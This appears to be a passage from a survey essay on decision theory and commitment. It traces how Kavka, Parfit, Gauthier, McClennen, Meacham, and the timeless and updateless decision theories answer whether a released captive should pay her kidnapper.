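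Kavka's paradoxes are mainly about morality, but he notes that self-interest produces a similar conflict. A small country may be able to deter a large one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. Suppose this disposition reduces the chance of invasion from 10% to 1%, an invasion would do the country 1,000,000 units of harm, and resisting would add another 1,000,000. On average, the disposition prevents 90,000 units of harm through deterrence and adds 10,000 through resistance, so the country is better off having it. But if the invasion happens anyway, resisting adds 1,000,000 units of harm and achieves nothing.

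Kavka explains the conflict by pointing out that a deliberate intention is part of two acts. It completes the act of forming the intention and begins the act the agent intends to perform. Usually both acts serve the agent's aims or neither does. In the small country's case, only forming the intention does, so the intention looks rational or irrational depending on which act one considers. Kavka thinks people normally and properly judge an intention by the reasons for doing the intended act.

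The country's leader might try to resolve to resist. Kavka thinks this won't give her a rational intention, because she knows that when the time came she would have conclusive reasons not to resist. She could instead let a machine or a vengeful subordinate make the decision, or try to become vengeful herself. In the nuclear case, Kavka calls the last option corrupting oneself and concludes that morality could require a good person to attempt it.

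Kavka answers the objection that bluffing is much easier by saying that a person can try to acquire the intention and bluff if she fails. Some people already have the useful disposition, and it may be a mistake for them to get rid of it. A captive with a superstitious dread of breaking promises, for example, would be unwise to argue herself out of it in the cell.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) gives an example without a threat. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She can then change her mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

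She would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. But drinking the toxin won't earn her anything, because by the time she drinks it she will either have the money or not. She knows this in advance, and if she plans to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink.

Kavka's contract forbids the person who receives the offer to hire a hypnotist, make herself forget the relevant facts, or arrange a penalty for not drinking. She hopes to find that previous winners were the people who went on to drink, which would make the case look more like Newcomb's problem, but nobody has received the offer before. Kavka allows that a promise to herself that she will drink might help if she were one of the strange people who take pride in never breaking such promises, but she isn't.

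He concludes that she can't form the intention without tricks of this kind, or at least would find it extremely difficult. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, and the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. He compares intentions to beliefs, which people also can't adopt just because they would be useful.

The captive has much the same problem. If Kavka is right, wanting to live isn't enough to make her sincerely intend to pay. The kidnapper is also harder to satisfy than the billionaire, who pays for the intention alone. The kidnapper wants the money, so even if she sincerely intended to pay, he might leave her to die because he expected her to change her mind once she was home.

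### Parfit and rational irrationality

If the captive can't simply decide to pay, she might try to become a different sort of person. Parfit (1984) asks whether this would be rational, and whether it would then be rational to pay. He starts from the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and that it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for himself. Parfit calls someone "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for him. The traveller in Parfit's desert is never self-denying and can't lie convincingly, so he spends the night there.

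Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do something he knows he won't do, so the traveller can't get a lift just by deciding to keep his promise. He can decide to pay only if he believes that he will stop being never self-denying.

Parfit doesn't think the stranded traveller's case refutes the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, the traveller's aim is for his life to go as well as possible, and it goes worse if he is never self-denying. So the theory implies that he should make himself trustworthy if he can.

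Parfit defends the strange-sounding claim that a theory can recommend becoming someone who acts irrationally by its own standards. He uses a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open the safe, threatening to shoot the owner's children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes. The police will take fifteen minutes to arrive. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could tell the police about his car. If the owner refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious.

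The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels around the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks him to continue. Threats can no longer make the owner open the safe, and the robber has less reason to fear that he will record his number plate, so the robber can only flee. The owner might hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, so this risk is small compared with the danger he was in.

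Parfit thinks that any plausible theory would count taking the drug as rational, but that what the owner does under its influence is very irrational. He therefore rejects the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. He calls the owner's condition "rational irrationality". He concludes that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and that the later act is still irrational.

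The drugged man is hardly choosing what to do, so he is a poor comparison for a captive who calmly sends a bank transfer. Another of Parfit's cases is closer to hers. Two men who can't deceive anyone live on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself always carry out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He uses the bomb to make the other man his slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, which requires making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. One day the master forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave calmly acts on his new belief and refuses, and they both die.

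Parfit thinks the slave was rational to acquire the belief but irrational to refuse, because he knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one. He concludes that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to make oneself believe it was rational. He applies this to promises too. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the belief that it is rational to keep costly promises is false, even if it is useful. If the theory is false, its support for adopting the belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

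This is a good objection to anyone who defends paying the ransom only on the grounds that becoming a payer was useful. Her position at home is even weaker than the drugged man's, since he would have been foolish to take an antidote while the robber was still there. Once the captive is safe, she would gain 1,000 by losing her disposition to pay, so the principle Parfit rejects wouldn't support her paying even if it were true.

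The captive's disposition, however, saved her life, and acting on it means paying the kidnapper a comparatively small sum. In the coconut case, the slave died because he acted on a disposition that had failed to prevent the threat. Someone could agree that he should have handed over the coconut and still think that the captive should pay. Parfit allows that there may be other reasons to think it rational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for the person who made it.

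Parfit also thinks that people who couldn't deceive each other would probably do best to become trustworthy and disposed to ignore threats. It isn't obvious what such a person would do in the captive's place, because the captive made her promise in response to a threat. They might never have made the promise, but if they had, their trustworthiness would count in favour of keeping it. David Gauthier, Parfit's main opponent on this question, denied that a disposition could be rational to adopt but irrational to act on.

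## When a good plan calls for a costly act: Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, 1984–2010

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), a paper about threats to retaliate, the Canadian philosopher Gauthier argued that if a plan is rational to adopt, it is also rational to carry out, even if doing so leaves the agent worse off and achieves nothing. Ten years later he gave up part of this view, but kept the part that implies the released captive should pay.

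### Sticking to a threat that has failed

According to the 1984 paper, an agent whose threat has failed should carry it out if she still thinks that making the threat was her best bet given what she knew at the time.

In Kavka's example, a small country reduces its expected loss by being disposed to resist any invasion, so it should intend to resist. If the invasion comes anyway, under Gauthier's rule the leader should still resist, although doing so doubles the harm and achieves nothing. She may change her mind if her situation is very different from the one she planned for, or if she finds that she never had a good reason for the plan. Bad luck alone is not a reason to change it, because she had already allowed for a small chance of invasion.

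If Gauthier is right, the leader doesn't need the machine or vengeful subordinate that Kavka suggested. She can simply decide to resist, because she would have sufficient reason to do so when the time came.

David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains* (1984) describes two ways to escape Kavka's paradox. The philosopher Anthony Kenny held that even forming the intention to retaliate is wrong, while Gauthier held that carrying it out is right. Lewis himself thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires.

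The released captive should pay under the 1984 rule. Suppose that in her cell she thought the kidnapper would free her with probability 0.9 if she sincerely intended to pay, and would otherwise certainly leave her to die. Her expected loss was then 100,900 with the intention and 1,000,000 without it. She has no reason to revise these estimates once she is home, so under the rule she should still send the money.

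### The test of 1994

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with a story adapted from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help next week only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, he has nothing to gain by helping. He is in the same position as the captive at home, except that nobody has threatened him.

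The farmer would like to give his neighbour a sincere assurance that he will help, but he can't if he thinks he will have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes. (Gauthier avoids the word "promise" to keep morality out of his discussion of rationality.) Even if the farmer's reason for helping is stronger this week than it will be later, he still can't sincerely say that he will help, because he already knows how he will weigh his reasons then.

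The farmer could also try to convince himself of a false theory of rationality, as Parfit would advise. Gauthier thinks this advice depends on a mistaken comparison between actions and beliefs. A useful belief can be false because truth is a standard that doesn't depend on how people reason. Parfit treats actions as if they had a similar standard, which is whether each one makes the rest of the agent's life go as well as possible. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this standard. He thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. If the farmer deliberates in a way that leads him to return help, he loses some time in the second week but gets his harvest in with his neighbour's help.

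Gauthier thinks people should break some commitments. Someone might sincerely promise to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting that he has to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks he should break the promise if the friend would barely mind. But suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If the buyer could break any agreement he later thought too generous, nobody would trust his offers. So Gauthier counts a commitment as foolish only if keeping it leaves the agent worse off than if he had never made one. The buyer should pay the $100 as long as the object is worth at least that much to him.

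The full test works as follows.

1. The agent sets aside any act that she could not have intended when she made her commitment. She estimates how well her life will go if she chooses the best of the acts that remain.
2. She estimates how well her life would have gone if she had made neither this commitment nor any alternative to it.
3. If her life goes at least as well with the commitment, she keeps it. Otherwise she does whatever is best for her now.

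The captive could not have sincerely promised to pay while intending to keep the money, so she rules out keeping it. She should pay, because she loses 1,000 by paying and would have lost 1,000,000 if she had promised nothing.

Gauthier gives the same answer to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays a woman a million dollars for intending to drink something that will make her ill for a day. If she drinks it, she is ill but much richer than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier points out that it would be worth her while to spend an uncomfortable night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into her mouth, if the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention. Simply deciding to drink gets her the same million without the uncomfortable night. His opponents can agree with all of this and still say that drinking the toxin is irrational once she has the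 money.

The 1984 and 1994 tests can give different answers if the captive later reads in the newspaper that her kidnapper always frees his captives, whatever they say. Under the 1984 test, she should still pay, because her promise was a good bet given what she knew in the cell. But she would have gone free anyway, so paying would leave her 1,000 worse off than if she had never promised, and under the 1994 test she should keep the money. If she is unsure whether he would have freed her anyway, she should pay as long as she thinks there was more than a one in a thousand chance that he would have killed her if she had stayed silent.

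### Why failed threats are different

Gauthier's example of a threat involves two farms on the same lane. The owner of the farther farm stops helping to maintain the part they share, because he expects his neighbour to maintain it alone. The neighbour threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, although she would prefer doing all the work to having no usable lane. Without the threat, she would have maintained the lane by herself, so she is worse off if the threat fails and she carries it out. Under the 1994 test, she should therefore not carry it out, and if she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat.

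The same verdict applies to Kavka's small country. If it resisted the invasion, it would lose twice as much as if it had never planned to resist.

Gauthier changed his mind about threats because a failed threat shows the agent that she was wrong to think making it was her best course of action. If she carries it out anyway, she ignores this information. An assurance normally doesn't reveal such a mistake. The farmer got the help he wanted by giving his assurance, and the captive got home by promising to pay.

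This is a good reason to treat successful promises and failed threats differently, but the test also rules out some useful promises. Gauthier imagines a farmer for whom exchanging help with a neighbour is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to assure her that he will return her help. But if he is unlucky, returning it will leave him with 0, less than the 5 he would get alone, and under the test he should break his word. He can therefore sincerely promise to return her help only if he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she harvests alone. His conditional promise is worth only 8 to her on average, so she turns it down.

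Gauthier answers this by applying the test to whole policies. A farmer who makes many such exchanges gains 1.4 from each on average, so he may be better off paying up in a bad year than if he had never had a policy of giving assurances. Policies can also make some threats rational. Suppose a firm's policy of matching price cuts deters nine cuts, saving the firm 10 each time, but the firm loses 40 matching a tenth. It is still 50 better off than without the policy, so by this test it should match the cut.

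If responding to the tenth cut would cost the firm 200, it should back down. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would be a disaster outweighing everything the agent gained from her policy. He thinks a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even if it would very probably work.

His limit also affects people who resist threats. Gauthier suggests that a policy of resistance might be the rational response to threateners. Suppose a kidnapper will kill a captive unless she hands over the 1,000 in her pocket. If refusing such demands was her best policy in advance, then under the 1984 test she should refuse and die. Under the 1994 test, she compares dying with the outcome of having no policy, which is losing 1,000. She should then hand over the money, unless her policy has already done her enough good to outweigh her death.

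Gauthier admits that the new test has a drawback. An agent who follows it cannot make an apocalyptic threat, even when such a threat might be her only way to avoid a serious misfortune. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who follows it will do best as judged from every point in time.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit finished his reply to Gauthier in 1994 but didn't publish it until 2001, and he says he hasn't tried to take Gauthier's latest work into account. He mainly disputes Gauthier's claim that acting on a disposition is rational if the disposition is good for the agent. He argues that this claim fails however Gauthier words it.

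Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent had good reason to acquire it. In Parfit's desert-island case, this means a slave who has made himself ignore threats should refuse to hand over a coconut and let his master's bomb kill them both. Gauthier accepted this, but later said the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Keeping the disposition would now kill the slave, so he may give it up.

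Parfit then changes the story so that the slave would have died some time ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats. This disposition has made his life go better overall, so on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse the coconut and die. Parfit adds that rescuers have just landed on the beach, and the slave will soon be free if he gives in. It would clearly be rational for him to get rid of his disposition if he could. Parfit can't see why it should be rational to act on a disposition that it would be irrational to keep.

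Gauthier could instead say that an agent should act on a disposition only while having it is good for her. The slave could then hand over the coconut. But Parfit points out that trustworthiness is useful when people make agreements but often isn't when they have to keep them. If somebody could break a promise quickly and secretly, she would do better to lose her trustworthiness just long enough to break it. Once home, the captive is in this position, so this version of Gauthier's view implies that she should keep the money.

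Parfit also returns to the man who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. Gauthier had said that the man's crazy behaviour was rational because it helped to convince the robber. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the behaviour achieves nothing. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that this is rational because it results from a state that is good for the man to be in, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

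Parfit also rejects the claim that a policy requires certain actions. He says only the intention or disposition is necessary for the policy to succeed, and that the actions are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". The captive had to be someone who would pay, but actually sending the money did nothing to get her released.

Parfit's last main argument is that Gauthier's theory could be useful to believe and still be false. If a demon rewarded people for thinking that rational acts require being named Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, that belief would also be useful but false.

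With *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier can now agree that burning the manuscripts is irrational. The man could have taken the drug while intending to keep his manuscripts safe, so the 1994 test doesn't require him to burn them. Under the test, people are bound by commitments they have made, but an act isn't rational just because a useful state of mind caused it.

Gauthier is proposing an account of what makes acts rational, on which ways of deliberating are assessed before individual acts. He can therefore also deny that he is inferring that an act is rational from the usefulness of believing that it is. He argues that his account is better because an agent who follows it doesn't have to find ways around her own rationality. Parfit doesn't think this is an advantage. He says that irrational reasoning can also bring rewards, and nobody concludes that it is therefore good reasoning. Gauthier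 concedes that a view like Parfit's isn't formally inconsistent.

If Parfit says that the captive should lose her trustworthiness once she is home, Gauthier can reply that a captive who agreed with Parfit would already expect to break her promise while in her cell, so she couldn't sincerely make it. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to be rationally trustworthy only until her release. It doesn't refute Parfit, who can say that the captive is better off not believing the truth about rationality.

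The modified coconut case is harder for Gauthier. The slave would have died long ago without his policy, so he is better off refusing the coconut than if he had never adopted the policy. The 1994 test therefore seems to require him to refuse. Gauthier could say that a sensible policy would make an exception for certain death, but Parfit quotes him as saying that any exception might have made the disposition less valuable in advance. The same test also requires paying 1,000 after a rescue, which is much easier to accept than dying over a coconut.

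### Where the captive's plan begins

Gauthier's test compares the captive's life with how it would have gone without her commitment, so the result depends on when the commitment began. If it began with her promise in the cell, it saved her life. But suppose she had long had a policy of keeping all her promises, and the kidnapper chose her because everyone knew this. Then without the policy, she would never have been in the cell.

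Suppose captivity is as bad for her as losing 50,000, so a captive who goes home and pays loses 51,000 in total. The 1994 test then gives these results.

| What she knows at home | If the plan began with her promise | If the plan began with her policy |
|---|---|---|
| He would have taken her anyway and left her to die if he didn't believe her. | Pay | Pay |
| He took her because she keeps promises, and would have left her to die if he didn't believe her. | Pay | Keep the money |
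| He would have taken her anyway and freed her whatever she said. | Keep the money | Keep the money |

The victim may not know why her kidnapper chose her. Suppose people known to keep such promises have a 2% chance of being kidnapped, and people known to break them have a 0.5% chance. Before any kidnapping, the policy of keeping them has an expected loss of 1,020, against 5,000 for the policy of breaking them, so she should pay under the 1984 test. If she learns nothing about her kidnapper's motives, she should also pay under the 1994 test. There is a one in four chance that he would have taken her even if she had been known to break such promises, so her expected loss without her policy would have been 250,000, much more than the 51,000 she loses with it.

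If promise-breakers had only a 0.05% chance of being victims, their policy would cost just 500 on average, and she should not pay under either test. If the policy of paying was a good bet but she discovers that the kidnapper chose her because of it, she should still pay under the 1984 test but not under the other.

She might discover this while she is still in the cell. If she judges her promise as part of her old policy, she can't sincerely make it, and she dies. But Gauthier says that someone with a foolish commitment should do whatever is now best for her, which here is to drop the policy and make a fresh promise that she judges only by what happens from then on. His test seems to allow this, and it saves her life. But a kidnapper who understands her reasoning can then expect her to pay regardless of her earlier policy, so dropping it won't protect her from the next kidnapper.

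Gauthier starts from commitments an agent has actually made. If two kidnapped women made the same promise to pay in the same circumstances, but only one had a policy beforehand, only she would have to pay. This is strange if the kidnapper chose and released them for the same reasons.

### Resolute choice

The American philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts two ways of planning. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and lets it determine her later choices. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an online essay, sums up his view as following through on plans "even when they become locally harmful".

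A sophisticated captive expects to keep the money once she is home, so she rules out any plan that relies on her paying voluntarily and has to look for a device that would force her to pay. A resolute captive with the same preferences and information does better, since she gets home for 1,000 without needing such a device.

The resolute captive is supposed to choose to pay. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, thinks that an agent who has truly bound herself no longer decides anything and just executes her plan. If resoluteness were only that, it would be a useful mechanism that Parfit could accept.

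Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. In the cell, the captive can easily see why the plan is best, but she doesn't have to pay until she is home, when following the plan is no longer best for her. She remembers why she adopted it and may be very glad she did. But that memory gives her a reason to pay only if a past perspective can have authority over her present choice, which Parfit denies.

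### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Resolute choice also applies only if the captive has made a plan. Suppose that the kidnapper finds her unconscious, reads in her diary that she always repays people who save her life, and concludes that she will pay him. He drives her home and leaves his bank details on the table. She has made no promise and has no particular plan to follow through on.

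Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a theory that applies even here. He responds to a paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne on agents who cannot bind themselves to future actions. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up to finish within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the next is a quarter, and so on, and each is worth its size to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units.

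Taking one more piece never turns a finite total into an infinite one, so Eve always does better by taking the piece in front of her. She takes them all and ends up at −9, although she could have stayed at 0 by refusing every piece. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory, and that Eve's trouble is that she can't bind herself. Meacham thinks this is a poor defence, because it amounts to saying that Eve would be fine in some other situation. He accepts that a theory isn't at fault if no theory could help an agent who can't bind herself. But he thinks some theories could, and he offers cohesive decision theory as an example. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start, if she had been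 able to.

Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as a rule that picks an act for every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's beliefs, her values and the acts open to her. The value of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, and iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued it. The term ic(w : CS) is how likely she initially thought w would be if she followed the strategy, and it can be read evidentially or causally. She finds the strategy with the highest total and takes the action it specifies for the problem she now faces.

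Her strategy can still depend on what she has learned, so that she does one thing in the cell and another at home. But she doesn't use what she has learned to decide which strategy is best, so being safe now doesn't count against a strategy of paying. She should pay if that strategy would have looked best at the start, whether or not she promised or planned to, and she needs no unusual willpower to do so.

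The verdict now depends on how early "the start" is. If the captive imagines binding herself in the cell, she will choose to pay. If she imagines binding herself earlier, before the kidnapping, she must also consider whether being someone who pays would attract kidnappers. With the figures above, she would bind herself to pay if promise-breakers had a 0.5% chance of being victims, and to refuse if they had a 0.05% chance.

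Meacham's theory goes back further than either. In a footnote, he considers using the agent's first actual beliefs, but thinks this would be arbitrary. He prefers her "ur-priors", the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Another possibility is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

With no evidence at all, the captive wouldn't know whether kidnappers exist, let alone how they choose their victims. She would have to weigh every kind of kidnapper she might meet by its ur-prior, the probability it has before any evidence. People disagree about whether there is one correct set of ur-priors. If there isn't, two captives with the same history and information could have different obligations at home. Using ur-priors does remove the difference between the women in identical cells, since it no longer matters whether either had made a policy. But the captive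 may have no idea how to work out what she should do.

Meacham expects people to ask why an agent should act on her initial beliefs when she now has better ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current beliefs, the question assumes the theory he is challenging. He thinks the theory should be judged by whether its recommendations seem right. His reply is fair, but it will do little to persuade someone who finds it obvious that the captive should keep her money.

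He also mentions some recommendations of his theory that seem wrong. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the evidential form of the theory recommends taking only the box that is supposed to hold the million, whatever people see in it. Someone who sees that it is empty would leave the thousand dollars in the other box and get nothing. The theory also implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there, because her best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she is almost sure that she will drink.

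## Timeless and updateless decision theory, 2006–2015

Meacham's theory recommends doing what one would have bound oneself to do, but it can be read causally or evidentially, and the two readings can differ on whether the released captive should pay. Suppose the kidnapper predicted her choice by questioning her identical twin, who reasons exactly as she does. No commitment the captive could have made would have caused her twin to answer differently. On the causal reading she should therefore keep the money, even though her choice is certain to match her twin's answer. Several writers, most of them interested in artificial intelligence, tried to base a decision rule on this kind of match.

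### Drescher on choices that other people can predict

In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) defends cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Drescher argues that if defecting is right for one player, it is also right for the other, who faces the same problem. He concludes that a player can cooperate as a means to the other's cooperation, even though she doesn't cause it.

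His book also contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can see into both boxes. One holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected her to leave the $1,000 whether the second box looked full or empty. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Someone who always leaves the $1,000 gets $990,000 on average, while someone who always takes both boxes gets $11,000. But someone who sees a full box knows the million is already there, just as the captive knows she is already home.

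### Yudkowsky's timeless theory

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out a rule with similar results. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) treats a choice as the output of an abstract computation that can be carried out in more than one place. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 both show 56, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a kidnapper who predicts the captive accurately must arrive at the same answer as she does.

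A captive who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) would reason at home as follows.

1. Her present reasoning settles what she does at home after promising to pay.
2. The answer appears twice, once in what she now does and once in the kidnapper's earlier prediction.
3. If the answer were "refuse", he would have predicted this and left her to die, a loss of 1,000,000.
4. If the answer is "pay", he predicted that and freed her, and she loses 1,000.

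She sends the money. She doesn't need to have made a plan, and it doesn't matter whether the kidnapper studied her or her twin.

For a timeless agent, step 3 still counts even when she knows that she is alive and at home. She learns from what she observes, but when she asks what would have happened if her reasoning had given a different answer, she lets everything that depends on that answer change too. This includes her release, which depends on her answer through the kidnapper's prediction. Arbital uses this reasoning to explain why a timeless agent pays the driver in the desert even after reaching the city.

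CDT and EDT both hold her release fixed, and their defenders can object that she is comparing paying with being back in the cell, which can't happen. If she refuses, she will be at home with her 1,000, and the kidnapper will have made a mistake. A defender of TDT can answer that she is choosing what her reasoning outputs, and that an accurate kidnapper would not have freed someone whose reasoning outputs "refuse". The two sides disagree about which facts a person should hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently, and knowing more about the case wouldn't settle that.

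Yudkowsky's argument starts from McClennen's resolute chooser, who sticks to a plan without paying for a device to enforce it. He thinks it would be better still to decide in a way that needs no resolve. A captive who irrevocably orders the payment from her cell and a captive who decides to pay once she is home both end up free and 1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky argues that if the result is the same whenever she decides, a theory that approves of the early decision and condemns the late one is inconsistent over time.

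A causal theorist will reply that only the first captive brought about her own release. Yudkowsky uses a case in which EDT has the same trouble to try to show that this reply proves too much. People in a trial drink one of two sodas that they can't tell apart. One makes them unconsciously want chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000 after the trial, and the other makes them want vanilla and earns them nothing. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

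After drinking, an EDT agent chooses chocolate, which has an expected value of $900,000, against $101,000 for vanilla. Before drinking, she would rather bind herself to vanilla, which then has an expected value of $501,000, against $500,000 for chocolate. She could object that her choice is evidence about the soda only if she makes it after drinking. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who rejects this objection because the payoffs are the same either way should also reject the causal theorist's objection.

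The comparison is good, but a causal theorist can already dismiss the EDT agent's protest on the grounds that news has no value unless the act brings something about. She doesn't have to accept that only payoffs matter. Yudkowsky says at this point that he has not yet made the case for judging consistency by outcomes alone.

TDT also handles only some cases in which agents predict each other. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, says that it works when the other side's decision depends simply on the agent's own choice, as the driver's does. But if a threatener's decision depends on how his victim's decision would depend on his, the two can go on predicting each other's predictions without end, and Yudkowsky had no general way to stop this regress.

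### Counterfactual mugging

Another problem Yudkowsky couldn't solve came from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega, which predicts people accurately and never lies, tells a man that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, so it asks him for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given him $10,000, but only if it had predicted that he would pay after tails. The man had never heard of this game before the toss and will never meet Omega again. Nesov asks whether he should pay.

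Before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and being someone who would refuse was worth nothing. If he had known about the game in advance, he could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to somebody else if he refused Omega, much like the bet Schelling's house buyer makes. CDT and EDT agents would both be glad to do this before the toss. After tails, they both keep the $100.

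A timeless agent has a reason to pay the driver but not to pay Omega. The man's reasoning affects what Omega predicted, but not how the coin landed. Once he learns that it landed tails, he treats that as fixed, so Omega's prediction makes no difference to what he gets. Yudkowsky thought the man should pay, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. But Yudkowsky couldn't give a general rule under which the man decides as if he didn't know the result of the toss.

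The case is harder to accept than that of the released captive, who gets her life in return for her 1,000. Omega's victim gets nothing in return, and the person who would have received the $10,000 doesn't exist.

### Choosing a policy before looking

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rule that covers both cases. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes an algorithm that receives everything it remembers and observes as a single input and must choose an output. For each way the world might go, it works out what each output would lead to, including the effect on anyone who runs or predicts the algorithm. Unlike most decision rules, it keeps considering possibilities that its input has ruled out.

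This came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's first version scored one output at a time. That can go wrong when the best response to one input depends on the response to another, for example if two copies of an agent receive different numbers and win a prize only by making different choices. In 2010 he changed the rule to score whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

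EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a complete history of the world, U(E) is its value to the agent, and M(f, E) is how likely the agent, before receiving any input, considers E to be if it follows f. The agent then proceeds in four steps.

1. It lists every policy open to it.
2. It scores each policy with the formula.
3. It selects the policy with the highest score.
4. It looks up the act that this policy assigns to the input it has actually received.

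In Nesov's case, the only input that calls for a decision is "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100". The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. The man therefore follows the policy of paying and hands over the money when the coin lands tails. Even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, the man should pay as long as being a payer raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

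The formula looks much like Meacham's. The main difference is that M accounts for everything that follows logically from the algorithm's output, so the formula would cover a case in which the kidnapper questioned the captive's twin.

As with Meacham's strategies, an updateless agent's policy can still depend on what the agent observes. Dai gives the example of an algorithm that scores points for accurately stating the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to answer 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, as an agent that updates would. The two kinds of agent choose differently when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens in cases where it never makes that observation.

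An updateless captive would score her four policies in the same way. Suppose some kidnappers look for people with cash, while others accept a promise to pay. As before, being kidnapped and paying costs her 51,000 in total, and being killed costs her 1,000,000. The first kind of kidnapper takes her with probability 2% if she would pay in the cell and 0.05% if she would refuse. The second kind takes her with probability 2% if she would keep her promise and 0.5% if she wouldn't. Anyone who refuses in the cell, or whose promise the kidnapper doesn't believe, dies.

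| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Pay in the cell, pay from home | 2,040 |
| Pay in the cell, refuse from home | 6,020 |
| Refuse in the cell, pay from home | 1,520 |
| Refuse in both | 5,500 |

With these figures, she should refuse to hand over cash under threat but keep a promise to pay once she is free. CDT and EDT recommend the opposite in both situations. If she is one of the few kidnapped with cash, she should refuse to hand over 1,000, even though she will die. If her refusal deterred fewer kidnappers and the chance of being taken were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, refusing in the cell would cost her 2,000 on average, and she should pay there too.

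### Which possibilities should count?

Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on its prior. Commenters on Nesov's post soon reversed the answer by imagining a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability, before meeting either, that the man will meet No-mega and not Omega. Being a payer is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and being a refuser is worth p × $10,000, so he should pay Omega only if p is below about 33%. If p were higher, an updateless agent would refuse Omega even after meeting it.

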